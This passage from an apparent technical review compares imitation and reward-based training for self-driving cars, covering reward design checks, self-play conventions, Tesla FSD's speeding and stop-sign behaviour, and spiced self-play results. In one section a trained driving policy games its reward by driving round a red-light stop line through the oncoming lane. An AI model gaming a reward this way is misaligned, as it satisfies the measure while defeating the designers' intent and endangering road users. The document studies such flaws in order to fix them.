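TFv6 learned to handle many staged hazards from 73 hours of well-designed demonstrations, but someone first had to write a program that could handle each hazard and demonstrate it. A teacher trained with reward could replace that program, as in the distillation methods described earlier, but the skill would then have been learned from reward.

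*LEAD* also tests whether synthetic scenes help with rare situations on real roads. Waymo's end-to-end driving test uses recordings of situations that make up less than 0.03% of daily driving, and people rate the possible paths. A camera-only version of the policy scored 7.51 when trained on real data and 7.76 when also trained on CARLA images. Human drivers score 8.10, so the synthetic images closed about two-fifths of the gap.

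That gain is hard to interpret. A simple network that receives only the car's own motion scores 7.31, so the test does not sharply separate good planners from bad ones. The test is also open-loop. The researchers used the CARLA images only to teach their network to interpret scenes, so the improvement came from better perception, not from copying responses to danger.

### Finding and generating more examples

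Supporters of imitation reply that developers can search driving recordings for rare events instead of waiting for enough of them to appear in a random sample. The experiments described earlier give mixed evidence on whether this helps. Training on harder recordings improved behaviour cloning at Waymo, but further imitation of hard scenes made the PlannerRFT team's planner slightly worse on the smaller nuPlan dataset. Searching helps most when the archive is large enough to contain many examples of each hazard.

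Tesla has proposed finding rare situations while people drive, using software that runs in the background and flags moments when it would have acted differently from the driver. Liu and Feng point out that the published descriptions give no details. Gasgoo's *Pony.ai Unveils PonyWorld World Model 2.0* describes a further step by the robotaxi company Pony.ai, which says that PonyWorld 2.0 diagnoses its own weaknesses and identifies what data engineers should collect. This would directly address the shortage of data on rare situations, but it is the company's own claim, not a measured improvement.

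Another option is to generate the missing scenes from the recordings. KrASIA's *What exactly is a “world model” in smart driving?* explains that older simulators mostly replayed incidents or staged scripted ones, such as a pedestrian stepping out. A world model learns from recordings how traffic scenes develop and can produce new ones. The company comma.ai trains a driving policy inside such a model, where the policy's actions change the input it receives next. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* reports that the trained policy shipped in version 0.10 of openpilot, the company's driving software. The release shows that the method is practical but provides no evidence about emergencies.

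A world model that reproduces ordinary traffic will produce dangerous situations as rarely as real traffic does. To produce more of them, *World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) takes a model that has learned from recordings how other road users move and trains it to make one or two of them cause trouble for the planner. These road users choose from the same set of small movements as ordinary traffic, so they are less likely to move in physically unrealistic ways.

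Two attacking cars can be dangerous together but nearly harmless apart, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. Suppose the planner scores 0.95 when both cars behave normally, 0.9 when only the first attacks, 0.8 when only the second does, and 0.2 when both do. Nie and colleagues rerun the scene with one attacker behaving normally. Without the first car's attack, the score rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so that car gets credit for 0.6. Without the second car's attack, it rises to 0.9, so that car gets credit for 0.7. Each car also gets a share of the credit for the 0.75 drop in score that they cause together.

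The researchers then freeze the attackers and train the planner against them. They compare the planner with its original version under the same attack, so that an unavoidable crash does not count against it, and give the most weight to the cases where it does worst relative to the original. A penalty keeps it close to its original driving. Nie and colleagues report competitive results on nuPlan and InterPlan. Their planner first learned from human recordings but learns to handle the attacks through reward, so the method supports combining the two approaches more than imitation alone.

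### Reasoning about hazards nobody prepared for

Searching for hazards and generating them both depend on someone having recorded or imagined something similar beforehand. Liu and Feng note that people learn to drive in under 100 hours of training, and suggest that a model with broader knowledge might also manage without examples of every danger. For example, a language model trained on text about mattresses and vans could use that knowledge when a mattress falls from a van, even if no car in the fleet has encountered this before.

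Hallgarten and colleagues tested this idea on InterPlan in two ways. In one, a language model trained on 600 ordinary nuPlan scenes generated the car's path as a list of positions. It scored between 16 and 22, well below PDM-Closed's 42. In the other, the language model received a description of the scene once a second and chose a manoeuvre from a list, such as merging left, overtaking an obstacle or waiting, and PDM-Closed then computed the path. This method needed no training on driving data, and its best version scored 53.

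The gain came with more risk. In the lane-change scenes, the best version reached the target lane 43% of the time, which PDM-Closed never did, but its collision-avoidance score fell from 100 to 87. The models also switched back and forth between overtaking and waiting until the car got stuck behind the obstacle. A larger model of the same family scored 48 and GPT-3.5 scored 40, although GPT-3.5 did best at construction zones. All of these language models are several generations old, so their errors are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

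Pony.ai's chief technology officer is sceptical for a different reason. In KrASIA's *Why world models must do more than simulate*, he accepts that language models can help find scenarios and generate tests. But he considers negotiation the hardest part of driving, because the car and everyone else on the road are guessing each other's intentions. Alpamayo's results are consistent with this, since training on written explanations helped it stay on the road but made little measurable difference to its close encounters with other road users.

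## Flawed rewards and flawed human examples

Extra practice improves a policy only if the training target is good driving. A reward can reinforce driving that nobody wants, and human drivers demonstrate bad habits along with good ones.

### Checking a reward before training

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail, and introduces eight checks for a reward formula. A reward that fails any of the first four is definitely flawed, while failing any of the last four is only a warning sign.

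| Check | Sign of trouble | Result or example |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving instead of a result | 13 of 19 papers |
| Preferences | The reward ranks two drives in the opposite order to people | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Risk | Driving outscores staying parked at crash rates people would reject | 9 of 9 rewards |
| Loopholes | The policy has a bad habit that earns it reward | A racing car that always stayed in the centre of the track |
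| Missing terms | The reward leaves out something people care about | Progress counts but passenger comfort does not |
| Overlapping terms | Two terms count the same result | Separate penalties for collisions and repair costs |
| Trial and error | Designers adjust the reward until the policy drives well | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward or training set-up | 9 of 10 papers |

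A policy learns slowly if it earns points only on arrival, so shaping adds rewards and penalties for how it drives along the way. But driving that is usually good can sometimes be harmful. One reward in the review penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. A car that earns points for moving towards its goal and loses none for moving away can keep earning points by driving in circles forever.

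Knox and colleagues recommend reward-shaping methods that provably leave the best policy unchanged. One such method gives every state a score Φ and adds the change in that score, γΦ(*s*ₜ₊₁) − Φ(*s*ₜ), to the reward at each step. Without discounting (γ = 1), these additions sum to zero when a car drives in a circle and returns to its starting state.

The preference check compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. People would choose the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards for which the calculation was possible gave the crash a higher score.

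The risk check finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. If *G* is the total reward for a trip and *p* is the proportion of trips that succeed, the two are equal when

$$G(\text{parked})=p\,G(\text{success})+(1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Suppose a reward gives 1 point per kilometre and deducts 10 points for a crash. A 10 km trip scores 10 points if it succeeds and −5 if the car crashes halfway, while a parked car scores zero. Driving and staying parked score the same on average when one trip in three succeeds. Those three trips cover 20 km and include two crashes, so driving outscores staying parked as long as crashes are more than 10 km apart on average. To raise that threshold to 829,000 km, the average distance between police-reported crashes in the United States, the penalty would have to be 829,000 points.

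Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate a drunk 16- or 17-year-old would and still score higher than a parked car. One of the nine came from a racing game, which they say should not be held to the standards of real roads.

If the penalty for crashing is huge, a policy that crashes on most of its early drives could learn never to move, so designers have a reason to keep the penalty small. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that can already drive, or raising the penalty as the policy improves. They also suggest measuring every outcome in money, so that designers don't have to invent exchange rates between outcomes such as delay and injury. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

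A reward that fails the risk check can still produce a safe driver, because a trained policy mostly chooses between ways of driving, not between driving and staying parked. If braking for a stopped lorry adds only three seconds to a trip, even a 10-point collision penalty is enough to make braking the better choice. GIGAFLOW's cautious policy almost never crashed when driving among copies of itself, although its collision penalty was only as large as the reward for reaching a few destinations. A small penalty is a bigger problem where the safe choice takes much longer, such as at a busy left turn.

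Designers who tune a reward by trial and error would probably notice a car that drove in circles. But they fit the reward to one learning method and one set of tests, and it may work badly with others or after longer training. Even a reward term for progress is hard to get right. A car that always stops halfway makes the same average progress as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, but only the second is useful to a commuter.

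### The Tartu reward

In August 2026, Sisask and colleagues at the University of Tartu published a detailed account of what their self-play policies learned from a reward modelled on GIGAFLOW's. They trained on a map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. Each run lasted between 20 and 40 seconds and had 32 vehicles in an area 200 metres square, along with up to 48 stationary vehicles and some pedestrians who walked along fixed paths. All the traffic lights were off in half of the runs.

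Each moving vehicle gets up to eight waypoints, about five seconds apart at the speed limit. The main reward terms are below, where *v* is speed in m/s.

| Event | Reward | Range of the weight *w* |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | +0.25 | fixed |
| Hitting another vehicle | −*w*(1 + 0.1*v*) | 0 to 1 |
| Hitting the edge of the road | −*w*(1 + 0.1*v*) | 0 to 1 |
| Crossing a stop line on red | −*w* | 0 to 1 |
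| Accelerating, braking or cornering above 3 m/s² | −*w* per step | 0 to 0.01 |
| Moving along the lane at 2.5 m/s or more | up to +0.00025 per step | fixed |

Two more terms encourage vehicles to stay near the centre of the lane and point along it. The policy receives the weights as inputs. Each step lasts a tenth of a second.

A vehicle with a collision weight of 1 loses 2.0 points for a crash at 10 m/s, as much as it earns for reaching eight waypoints, or about 40 seconds of driving. The crash also ends the vehicle's run, so it earns nothing for the waypoints it would have reached later.

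Suppose this vehicle can save ten seconds, worth 0.5 points, by turning left through a tight gap. If it crashed, it would lose 2 points immediately and perhaps another 2 from missed waypoints. Ignoring discounting, the turn increases its expected reward as long as the risk of a crash is below about 11%, since 0.89 × 0.5 roughly equals 0.11 × 4. A human driver who took that risk every day would probably crash within a couple of weeks.

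With a collision weight of 0.1, the same crash subtracts only 0.2 points, less than the reward for one waypoint. The run also continues, because a collision ends it only for vehicles with a weight of at least 0.5. Such drivers make the traffic more varied, as in GIGAFLOW. Near the end of training, 49% of collisions involved at least one vehicle with a weight below 0.1, although only about 19% of randomly chosen pairs would include one. The researchers tested the policy with every weight at its maximum, so a low collision weight does not explain its failures in those tests.

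They trained two networks of about 600,000 parameters each, a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's, for eight to ten days on one GPU. One, a Transformer, gathered 57 years of driving experience, and the other, a simpler and faster network, gathered 630. In CARLA, the Transformer collided with other road users about as rarely as GIGAFLOW. But it scored 29 out of 100 on one set of routes, compared with GIGAFLOW's 93, largely because it broke traffic rules and left the road.

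Some red-light violations are a clear case of reward hacking, which means collecting reward in a way the designer did not intend. The simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalises a vehicle for touching it, but the line does not cover the oncoming lane. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations inspected, the car avoided the penalty by using the oncoming lane to drive round the line.

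The lane-direction term should discourage this manoeuvre. If the simulator measures the car's angle relative to the oncoming lane, the car loses up to about 0.25 points for each second it drives the wrong way. A two-second detour then leads to a 0.5-point deduction, about the same as for waiting ten seconds and half the penalty for crossing the line.

In most of the other 84% of violations, the car had crossed the line before the light turned red but had not fully entered the junction. CARLA counts this as a violation, but the training reward does not. GIGAFLOW committed very few red-light violations with a seemingly similar reward, and Sisask and colleagues cannot explain the difference.

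The reward has no term for stop signs. The Tartu map does not distinguish them from give-way signs, which are much more common there, so the researchers chose not to penalise cars for driving through stop signs. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations they watched in CARLA, the car had nobody to give way to. In 24% it stopped for another vehicle but in the wrong place, and in 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

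To test whether the policy used stop lines, the researchers set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time even though it had priority. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed who gave way in only one of the 63 encounters. The policy had learned to avoid collisions without learning who has right of way at a stop line.

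The policy treated pedestrians inconsistently. It stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crosswalk. When a pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14% of cases, passed behind the person in 71% and drove across in front in 15%. The reward has no term for giving way to pedestrians. The policy's inputs don't label pedestrians, though it can infer which road users are pedestrians from their size and speed.

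Some good habits emerged without a reward specifically for them. In 127 of 128 tests, a car that started in the wrong lane for its turn changed lanes in time, although before left turns it often waited until the last three seconds.

Sisask and colleagues propose an extra penalty for driving through a junction on red, which would remove the benefit of going round the line. A penalty for passing a waiting pedestrian would also be easy to add. Giving way at a stop line is harder to score because they have not found a general formula for deciding whether a car has done it, so they suggest learning such behaviour from human data. Larger networks and longer training might also help, but better optimisation alone would not remove a loophole in the reward.

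### Bad habits in human driving

People speed, roll through stop signs and follow too closely, so a policy that copies them may do the same. The best-known test case is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety case for European regulators, describes a neural network that imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans". But engineers also give FSD speed settings, so a bad driving habit may not have come from the training data.

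According to Basenor's *FSD vs. Rolling Stops* (2026), Tesla deliberately programmed FSD to make rolling stops in October 2020 and removed the behavior in 2022 under pressure from the US road safety regulator. FSD's rolling stops are therefore not evidence that imitation copies human faults.

With version 12 of FSD, the problem became one of imitation. At a demonstration reported by InsideEVs, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that version had no line of code for stopping at stop signs. It learned from videos of human drivers. Tesery's *Tesla's Unveiling of FSD V12* gives Musk's estimate that fewer than 0.5% of drivers come to a complete stop at stop signs. If that is right, a policy that copied drivers faithfully would roll through more than 99% of them.

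Tesla's tests in six European cities suggest that stop signs remain difficult. Safety drivers had to intervene at 191 of 2,707 stop signs, or 7.1%, compared with 0.8% of ordinary intersections. Of the 24 kinds of interaction, only bus lanes had a higher failure rate. The high rate at stop signs is consistent with a shortage of good examples, but the published figures do not show how many of the failures were rolling stops.

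Speeding is better documented, though its causes are mixed. In July 2026 the Belgian road safety group Johanna.be drove FSD for about 400 km over three days. *Tesla FSD zu schnell in Tempo 30* (Schock, 2026) reports that the car went too fast in 55% of the 30 km/h sections, at an average of 44 km/h. *Tesla FSD* (Machnig, 2026) reports that the car had recognised the 30 km/h zones, so it was not simply misreading signs.

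At the time, Tesla's software in Europe could exceed the limit by up to 50%, which allows 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. The average of 44 km/h is so close to this cap that the setting probably determined the car's speed. Human driving may still explain why the network used nearly all of the margin. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November the Dutch vehicle authority approved cutting the margin to 10%. The car's cap on the same street is now 33 km/h.

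A second setting, "Contextual Max Speed", allows human speeding to influence the car more directly. Engineers programmed it, but it adapts the car's speed to the flow of traffic. Claims Journal (2026) distinguishes it from "Speed Offset", which permits speeds above the legal limit. In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) asked the EU in September to reject two speed functions. EU member states may vote on the system on 15 December.

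Tesla defends contextual speed as a correction for wrongly detected limits. Its evidence is 680 European samples in which the car exceeded the detected limit with other vehicles nearby. In 98% of them, the car drove no faster than the median speed of surrounding traffic. The samples show that FSD rarely outpaces other speeding drivers, but they don't show how often it speeds or whether the detected limit was wrong.

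The Belgian testers also saw FSD try to pass cyclists where passing was illegal (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits*). A speed setting alone does not explain an illegal pass, so this is a more plausible case of a copied habit. Still, testers cannot trace a manoeuvre back to the training data from a road test, and the network may have misjudged the street or failed to recognise the restriction.

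Evidence on close following is weaker, but it suggests that FSD has not copied the average driver's tailgating. According to Tesla, automatic emergency braking activates 74–84% less often in North America with FSD than when people drive Teslas with the same safety features. A car that tailgated as much as the average driver would probably not show such a large drop. But drivers choose when to turn FSD on and can intervene before the emergency brakes do, and Tesla did not control for traffic density or weather.

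### Better demonstrations

Tesla has dealt with flawed human examples mainly by selecting good ones. Greenspun (2023) quotes a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk in which people grade customers' videos, looking for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". Tesla trained its planner on the videos that passed.

A large fleet can record many examples of good driving even if few drivers set them. If 1,000 recording cars each pass ten stop signs a day and one driver in 200 stops completely, the fleet would record 50 full stops a day, or about 18,000 a year.

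But drivers may have come to a full stop in many of those 18,000 cases because a car or pedestrian was crossing, so the policy can learn to stop for traffic and ignore the sign. The Tartu policy ended up with almost the same behaviour for a different reason. Engineers would need to include enough full stops at empty junctions in the training data, and these are probably the rarest kind.

Companies can also pay people to drive properly. Trained operators have driven nearly 2 million miles in Europe to collect what Tesla calls "Golden Manual" data. An operator can stop fully at every stop sign, including at an empty junction at night.

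Collecting careful demonstrations is more practical when a driving policy learns mostly from reward, because it needs fewer of them. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* trains a policy through self-play and keeps it close to human driving using as little as 30 minutes of demonstrations. It uses only the recording vehicle's own path, because that is usually the best driving in the scene. One person could check half an hour of recordings in a day, though such a small sample may contain no stop signs.

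The method also uses a short reward formula, as Lu and colleagues did with BC-SAC. The car gets +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. That reward alone would allow the car to arrive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

### Traffic rules as constraints

Neither good examples nor a penalty guarantees that a policy obeys a rule. If running a red light costs 1 point, a policy will run it whenever doing so earns more than 1 point elsewhere. A constraint removes that trade by limiting the violations themselves:

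$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tR(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tC(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

Here *C* is 1 when the car breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, and *d* is the amount of rule-breaking the designer allows. Training can enforce the limit by raising the penalty until violations fall below *d*. The limit applies to an average, so it does not rule out a violation on a particular drive. To prevent that, engineers need a check in the car itself, such as a speed cap that overrides the network.

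A constraint prevents only what its definition counts as a violation. If *C* counts only contact with the Tartu stop line, a car can satisfy the constraint by driving round the line. Some rules also need exceptions, since a car may have to cross a solid line to get past a broken-down lorry. A speed limit is easier to write as a constraint than "give way to pedestrians", because the limit is a number, while giving way requires judging what the pedestrian means to do.

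### Learning the reward from people

Engineers can use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from demonstrations instead of writing one. In a common version, the probability that a person chooses a drive is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its total reward *G*. If 99.5% of drivers roll through a stop sign and 0.5% stop, the inferred reward for rolling is higher by ln(199), or about 5.3 points, so a car trained to maximize that reward would be trained to roll through too.

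Preference-based learning asks people to compare two drives, *A* and *B*, and fits a reward to their answers:

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(G(A)-G(B))}}$$

If 90% of reviewers prefer the full stop, its reward is higher by ln(9), about 2.2 points. People often disapprove of things they do themselves, so preferences can correct a fault that demonstrations would pass on, but only if reviewers can see it. Two ten-second clips of motorway driving may look equally good even though one car is following far too closely, because nothing goes wrong in most such clips.

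Both methods have traditionally modeled the reward as a weighted sum of features that engineers chose in advance. If the engineers left out a feature for waiting pedestrians, the learned reward cannot reflect the value of stopping for them. A neural network can learn its own features, but the resulting reward is harder to inspect. Knox and colleagues add that nobody has a true reward for driving against which to compare a learned one, and that trusting a learned reward blindly would be unacceptable in a safety-critical system. They suggest applying the same checks to learned rewards as to handwritten ones, so engineers could at least find out whether a learned reward scores crashing higher than staying parked.

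### Which mistakes are easier to find and fix

Faults in human driving are easier to foresee than flaws in a reward. Engineers know before training that people speed and roll through stop signs, and they can count how often this happens in the recordings of human drivers. It is much harder to predict that a car will drive around the end of a stop line. The training reward did not register this as a violation, so Sisask and colleagues found it only because CARLA used a different rule for red lights and they then watched recordings of the car.

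Once someone has noticed a fault, it is usually easier to diagnose in a reward than in a cloned policy. The reward formula fits on a page, and engineers can calculate the reward for a manoeuvre with and without the fault. They can then change one term and train again, though the new term may create another loophole. If a cloned policy passes another vehicle illegally, the cause could be thousands of recordings, too few examples of a particular road sign or a perception error, and engineers may have to retrain the policy several times to find out which.

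How easily engineers can correct a fault also depends on which rule the car breaks. A cap limits speeding whichever way the policy learned to drive, as Tesla's change from 50% to 10% shows. Failing to give way is hard to correct with either method. A reward needs a definition of it, which Sisask and colleagues have not found, and recordings include both drivers who wait for pedestrians and drivers who don't.

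## Whether people can predict the car

Giving way is hard to define in a formula, partly because the right action depends on what the other driver expects. Suppose parked vehicles leave room for only one car at a time, and a self-driving car and a human driver arrive from opposite directions at the same moment. The table gives the payoffs, with the self-driving car's first.

| | Other car goes | Other car waits |
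|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car goes | −10, −10 | 2, 1 |
| Self-driving car waits | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

If both drivers go, they crash, and if both wait, neither gets anywhere. The other two outcomes, in which one goes and the other waits, are stable because neither driver would gain by changing only their own choice. Game theorists call such outcomes Nash equilibria, and a convention is a shared habit of choosing one of them. In many places, the driver with the parked vehicles on their side waits. The opposite convention would work just as well if everyone followed it.

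Nothing in self-play favors the human convention. The copies could settle on the opposite one, in which the car with the parked vehicles on its side goes first. Each car would still go half the time and wait half the time, averaging 1.5 points, the same as people get from their own convention. But if one of these cars drove among people, both cars would go and crash when the parked vehicles were on its side, and both would wait when they were on the other side. The average would fall to −5, although the policy is the same. Real drivers would often brake in time or wave the other car through, which the table leaves out, but they would still have misread the car.

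### Why self-play can learn the wrong convention

In two-player zero-sum games such as Go, an equilibrium strategy works against any opponent. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, show that this is no longer guaranteed when a game has several possible conventions. They ran self-play 20 times with ten simulated drivers on a small grid, who earned 1 point for reaching a destination and lost 5 for hitting each other. Some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right. Drivers scored much worse when they were moved into a group with the other convention.

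Lerer and Peysakhovich then added 20 observations of the target group to the training, two for each driver. That was enough for self-play to reach the right convention, although cloning the same 20 observations produced a poor driver. The observations only had to identify the convention, because the policy learned everything else through self-play. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), which uses the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, likewise describes self-play policies as brittle with people who follow other conventions.

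TerraZero's results in Singapore suggest that a map marking the direction of each lane determines which side cars drive on, but such a map does not determine who goes first. In *How Bad is Selfish Driving?*, Zanardi, Sessa and colleagues (2022) trained two to four cars at a simulated junction and a simulated merge, using the same reward in every training run. Different runs produced different "driving cultures", in which the cars crossed the junction in different orders. In the worst culture they found, the cars' total penalty was only 1.16 to 1.41 times that of the best solution, so the reward did little to steer training away from it.

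Separately trained policies can drive well together. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* mixed cars from different NOMAD training runs, and they drove together about as well as copies of a single policy. However, NOMAD has a human anchor, which may have steered every run towards the same convention. Agreement between policies also doesn't show that people would understand them.

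### Adding a little human driving

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, applied the same idea to recorded traffic. They cloned a policy from 200 nine-second recordings (30 minutes in all) and used it as the anchor for self-play, a method they called human-regularised PPO (HR-PPO).

A plain self-play policy collided in 4.0% of cases and HR-PPO in 3.0% when each drove among copies of itself. The rates rose to 24.2% and 10.1% when they drove among replayed human drivers. The plain policy collided most often when its path crossed another vehicle's, in 40–65% of those cases. Cornelisse and Vinitsky watched 50 scenes and concluded that HR-PPO left more room and anticipated the recorded drivers better.

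Those figures come from the scenes used in training. In 10,000 new scenes, HR-PPO collided with replayed traffic in 14.7% of cases, about as often as the clone that served as its anchor (14.4%). However, HR-PPO reached its goal in 76% of cases, compared with 44% for the clone.

A slow simulator had limited this experiment to 140 million training steps. In 2026 Cornelisse, Vinitsky and others repeated it with 20 billion, or 63 years of simulated driving, in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They call the method spiced self-play. Training takes 15 hours on one consumer GPU and minimises

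$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PPO}}(\pi)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\sum_a \tau(a\mid o)\,\log\frac{\tau(a\mid o)}{\pi(a\mid o)}\Big]$$

The first term is the usual PPO objective with its sign reversed, so that lower is better. In the second term, *o* is what the car observes, τ is the fixed cloned anchor, and π is the policy in training. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the anchor's. The weight λ is 0.075. The average covers the situations the policy encounters during self-play, including many that no human driver recorded.

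Suppose the anchor waits at the narrow gap with probability 80%. The divergence is 0.19 if the policy waits half the time and 1.9 if it waits only 5% of the time. Multiplying by λ gives penalties of about 0.014 and 0.14. These are small next to the penalty of 1 for a collision, so they matter most where the options have nearly the same reward, as with two equally good conventions.

This penalty also allows actions that the anchor never takes. If, in a single decision, swerving earns 1, braking earns 0 and the anchor always brakes, the best policy under this penalty swerves 92.5% of the time. Under the usual fine-tuning penalty, which swaps π and τ, the best policy would never swerve. A poor anchor therefore does less harm. The 30-minute clone reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road in 37% of scenes with replayed traffic, while the policy anchored to it did so in 97%.

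The next table shows the results in 10,000 new scenes with replayed traffic. SMART is the imitation model from BehaviorBench, and the table includes versions trained on different amounts of data. The version trained on 52 days of driving also had CAT-K fine-tuning.

| Method | Human driving copied | At-fault collisions | All collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | None | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Spiced self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% |
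| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Spiced self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 17.9% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% |

Thirty minutes of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds. The margins of error on the self-play at-fault rates are 0.2 to 0.5 points, so the results for 30 minutes, three hours and 30 hours do not clearly differ.

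Human data also slowed the car down. The plain policy finished its scenes in 3.8 seconds on average, and the spiced policy took 6.4. Discounting makes the plain policy rush even when it gains nothing by arriving early. The plain policy was typically 13 metres ahead of or behind the recorded driver's position along the route, compared with under 6 metres for the spiced policy. It also drove through narrow gaps where the spiced policy waited for others to pass.

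More training helped much more than the anchor did. Policies trained with plain self-play collided with replayed traffic in 27% of new scenes in the 2024 study and 2.7% in the 2026 study. The two tests differ in which car the policy controls, but this difference is unlikely to explain a tenfold drop.

### How fair the comparison with imitation is

The self-play policies receive a destination, while SMART generates likely movements from the scene so far. This is probably the main reason SMART reached the recorded driver's end point without a mishap in only 65% of scenes. Giving SMART a destination might also have changed how often it collided.

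The 30-minute figure covers only the driving that the anchor copied. Spiced self-play also takes its streets, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes. With only ten of those scenes and the same anchor, at-fault collisions rose to 14%. The 52-day figure understates SMART's data because it counts one car per scene, and the model also learned from the other road users. The researchers roughly estimate that the data for all road users together comes to seven months.

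The spiced policies' lead over imitation in avoiding at-fault collisions almost disappears in difficult traffic. In the 200 scenes where the recorded car's path crossed the most others, SMART had at-fault collisions in 2.7% of runs, the spiced policies with at least 30 minutes of data in 2.1–2.8%, and plain self-play in 4.9%. The spiced policies still completed 93–95% of these runs without a mishap, compared with 43% for SMART.

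As in BehaviorBench, SMART is a weak representative of imitation, so these results are weak evidence of how spiced self-play would compare with a strong imitation planner such as KE:SAI's. The comparison with plain self-play is more reliable because both policies had the same network, reward and training scenes. It shows that adding a little human driving to self-play makes it more compatible with recorded traffic.

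### What replayed drivers leave out

Replayed drivers are recordings, so they form no expectations about the self-driving car and cannot misread it. Replay can therefore test whether the car anticipates people, but not whether its own behavior is predictable to them.

A policy can also learn to do well in replay without learning to coordinate. In the 2026 study, policies trained alone among replayed traffic had an at-fault collision rate of 0.2–0.3% in replay, lower than that of spiced self-play, but their rate rose to 0.8–1.2% when every car ran the same policy. In the 200 difficult scenes, human data also helped less when the other cars could react. When those cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model, plain self-play had at-fault collisions in 3.8% of runs and the spiced policies in 2.2–3.6%.

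Replay is a particularly poor guide to how often other drivers would hit the car from behind. Subtracting at-fault collisions from all collisions leaves mostly collisions in which another road user hit the car's rear or side. These rose from 0.6% of scenes with plain self-play to 1.3% with 30 minutes of human data, and total collisions fell by only about a quarter. The car trained with human data drives more slowly, which may explain the increase, since the replayed cars behind it cannot brake in response. Human drivers usually would brake, unless the slowdown surprised them, but replay cannot show which of these collisions they would have avoided.

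Cornelisse and Vinitsky accept that only real driving can truly test whether a policy is compatible with people. In the meantime, they suggest pairing policies from separate training runs, using simulated drivers that react, or having people drive alongside the policy in virtual reality. Their results, like those for spiced self-play, come from recordings and simulated traffic, with no live drivers, pedestrians or passengers.

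Researchers could measure predictability directly by showing people a video of a car approaching a narrow gap, pausing it a second before the car starts through or stops, and asking which it will do. Repeating the test with a human-driven car in the same scene would give a baseline. In virtual reality, researchers could also count how often participants brake suddenly or hesitate.

### Realism and safety come apart

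The realism score from the Waymo sim-agents test is the closest thing to a standard measure of human-like driving. In *SPACER*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) tried to raise this score by anchoring self-play to a much stronger imitation model, a CAT-K model trained on Waymo's full public dataset. The CAT-K model sees the whole scene, while the self-play policy sees only its surroundings and has about 65,000 parameters, a fiftieth as many.

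SPACeR can use the reference model in two ways: a reward for actions that the reference considers likely, and a KL penalty that keeps the policy's probabilities close to the reference's. The penalty accounted for nearly all of the gain in realism. Adding it to a reward for reaching the goal gave a realism score of 0.73, while adding the likelihood reward instead gave 0.69. The policy scored 0.73 even with a reference model that scored 0.64. Spiced self-play similarly scored 0.725 with 30 minutes of human driving, compared with 0.680 for plain self-play, and did not improve with more human driving.

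Wu and colleagues compared TerraZero with these methods. Every vehicle in a scene ran the policy being tested. The last column gives the average distance from the recorded path in the closest of 32 attempts.

| Policy | Human driving in training | Realism | Collisions | Path error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-K | Imitation | 0.766 | 6.0% | 1.5 m |
| SPACeR | Anchor | 0.741 | 3.6% | 4.1 m |
| TerraZero | None | 0.740 | 0.6% | 6.1 m |
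| HR-PPO | Anchor | 0.716 | 4.4% | 12.3 m |
| Plain self-play | None | 0.710 | 3.8% | 12.7 m |

CAT-K drives the most like people but collides ten times as often as TerraZero, so a higher realism score does not mean safer driving. Chang and colleagues point out that if sensor noise makes a recorded car appear to hit something, a policy scores better by repeating the collision. The score can also penalise good driving. In one scene, the recorded driver turned into a car park, and SPACeR got a low map score for continuing safely along the road.

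TerraZero's near tie with SPACeR also hides some differences. Interaction with others makes up 45% of the score, position on the map 35% and the car's own motion only 20%. TerraZero scores 0.797 for interaction, slightly above CAT-K's 0.792, probably because it so rarely collides, but it scores only 0.412 for motion, compared with CAT-K's 0.490. Motion matters for prediction because an oncoming driver judges whether a car will give way largely from its speed and braking. TerraZero's overall realism also falls further behind SPACeR's for pedestrians and cyclists, whose motion is more varied, at 0.688 against 0.729.

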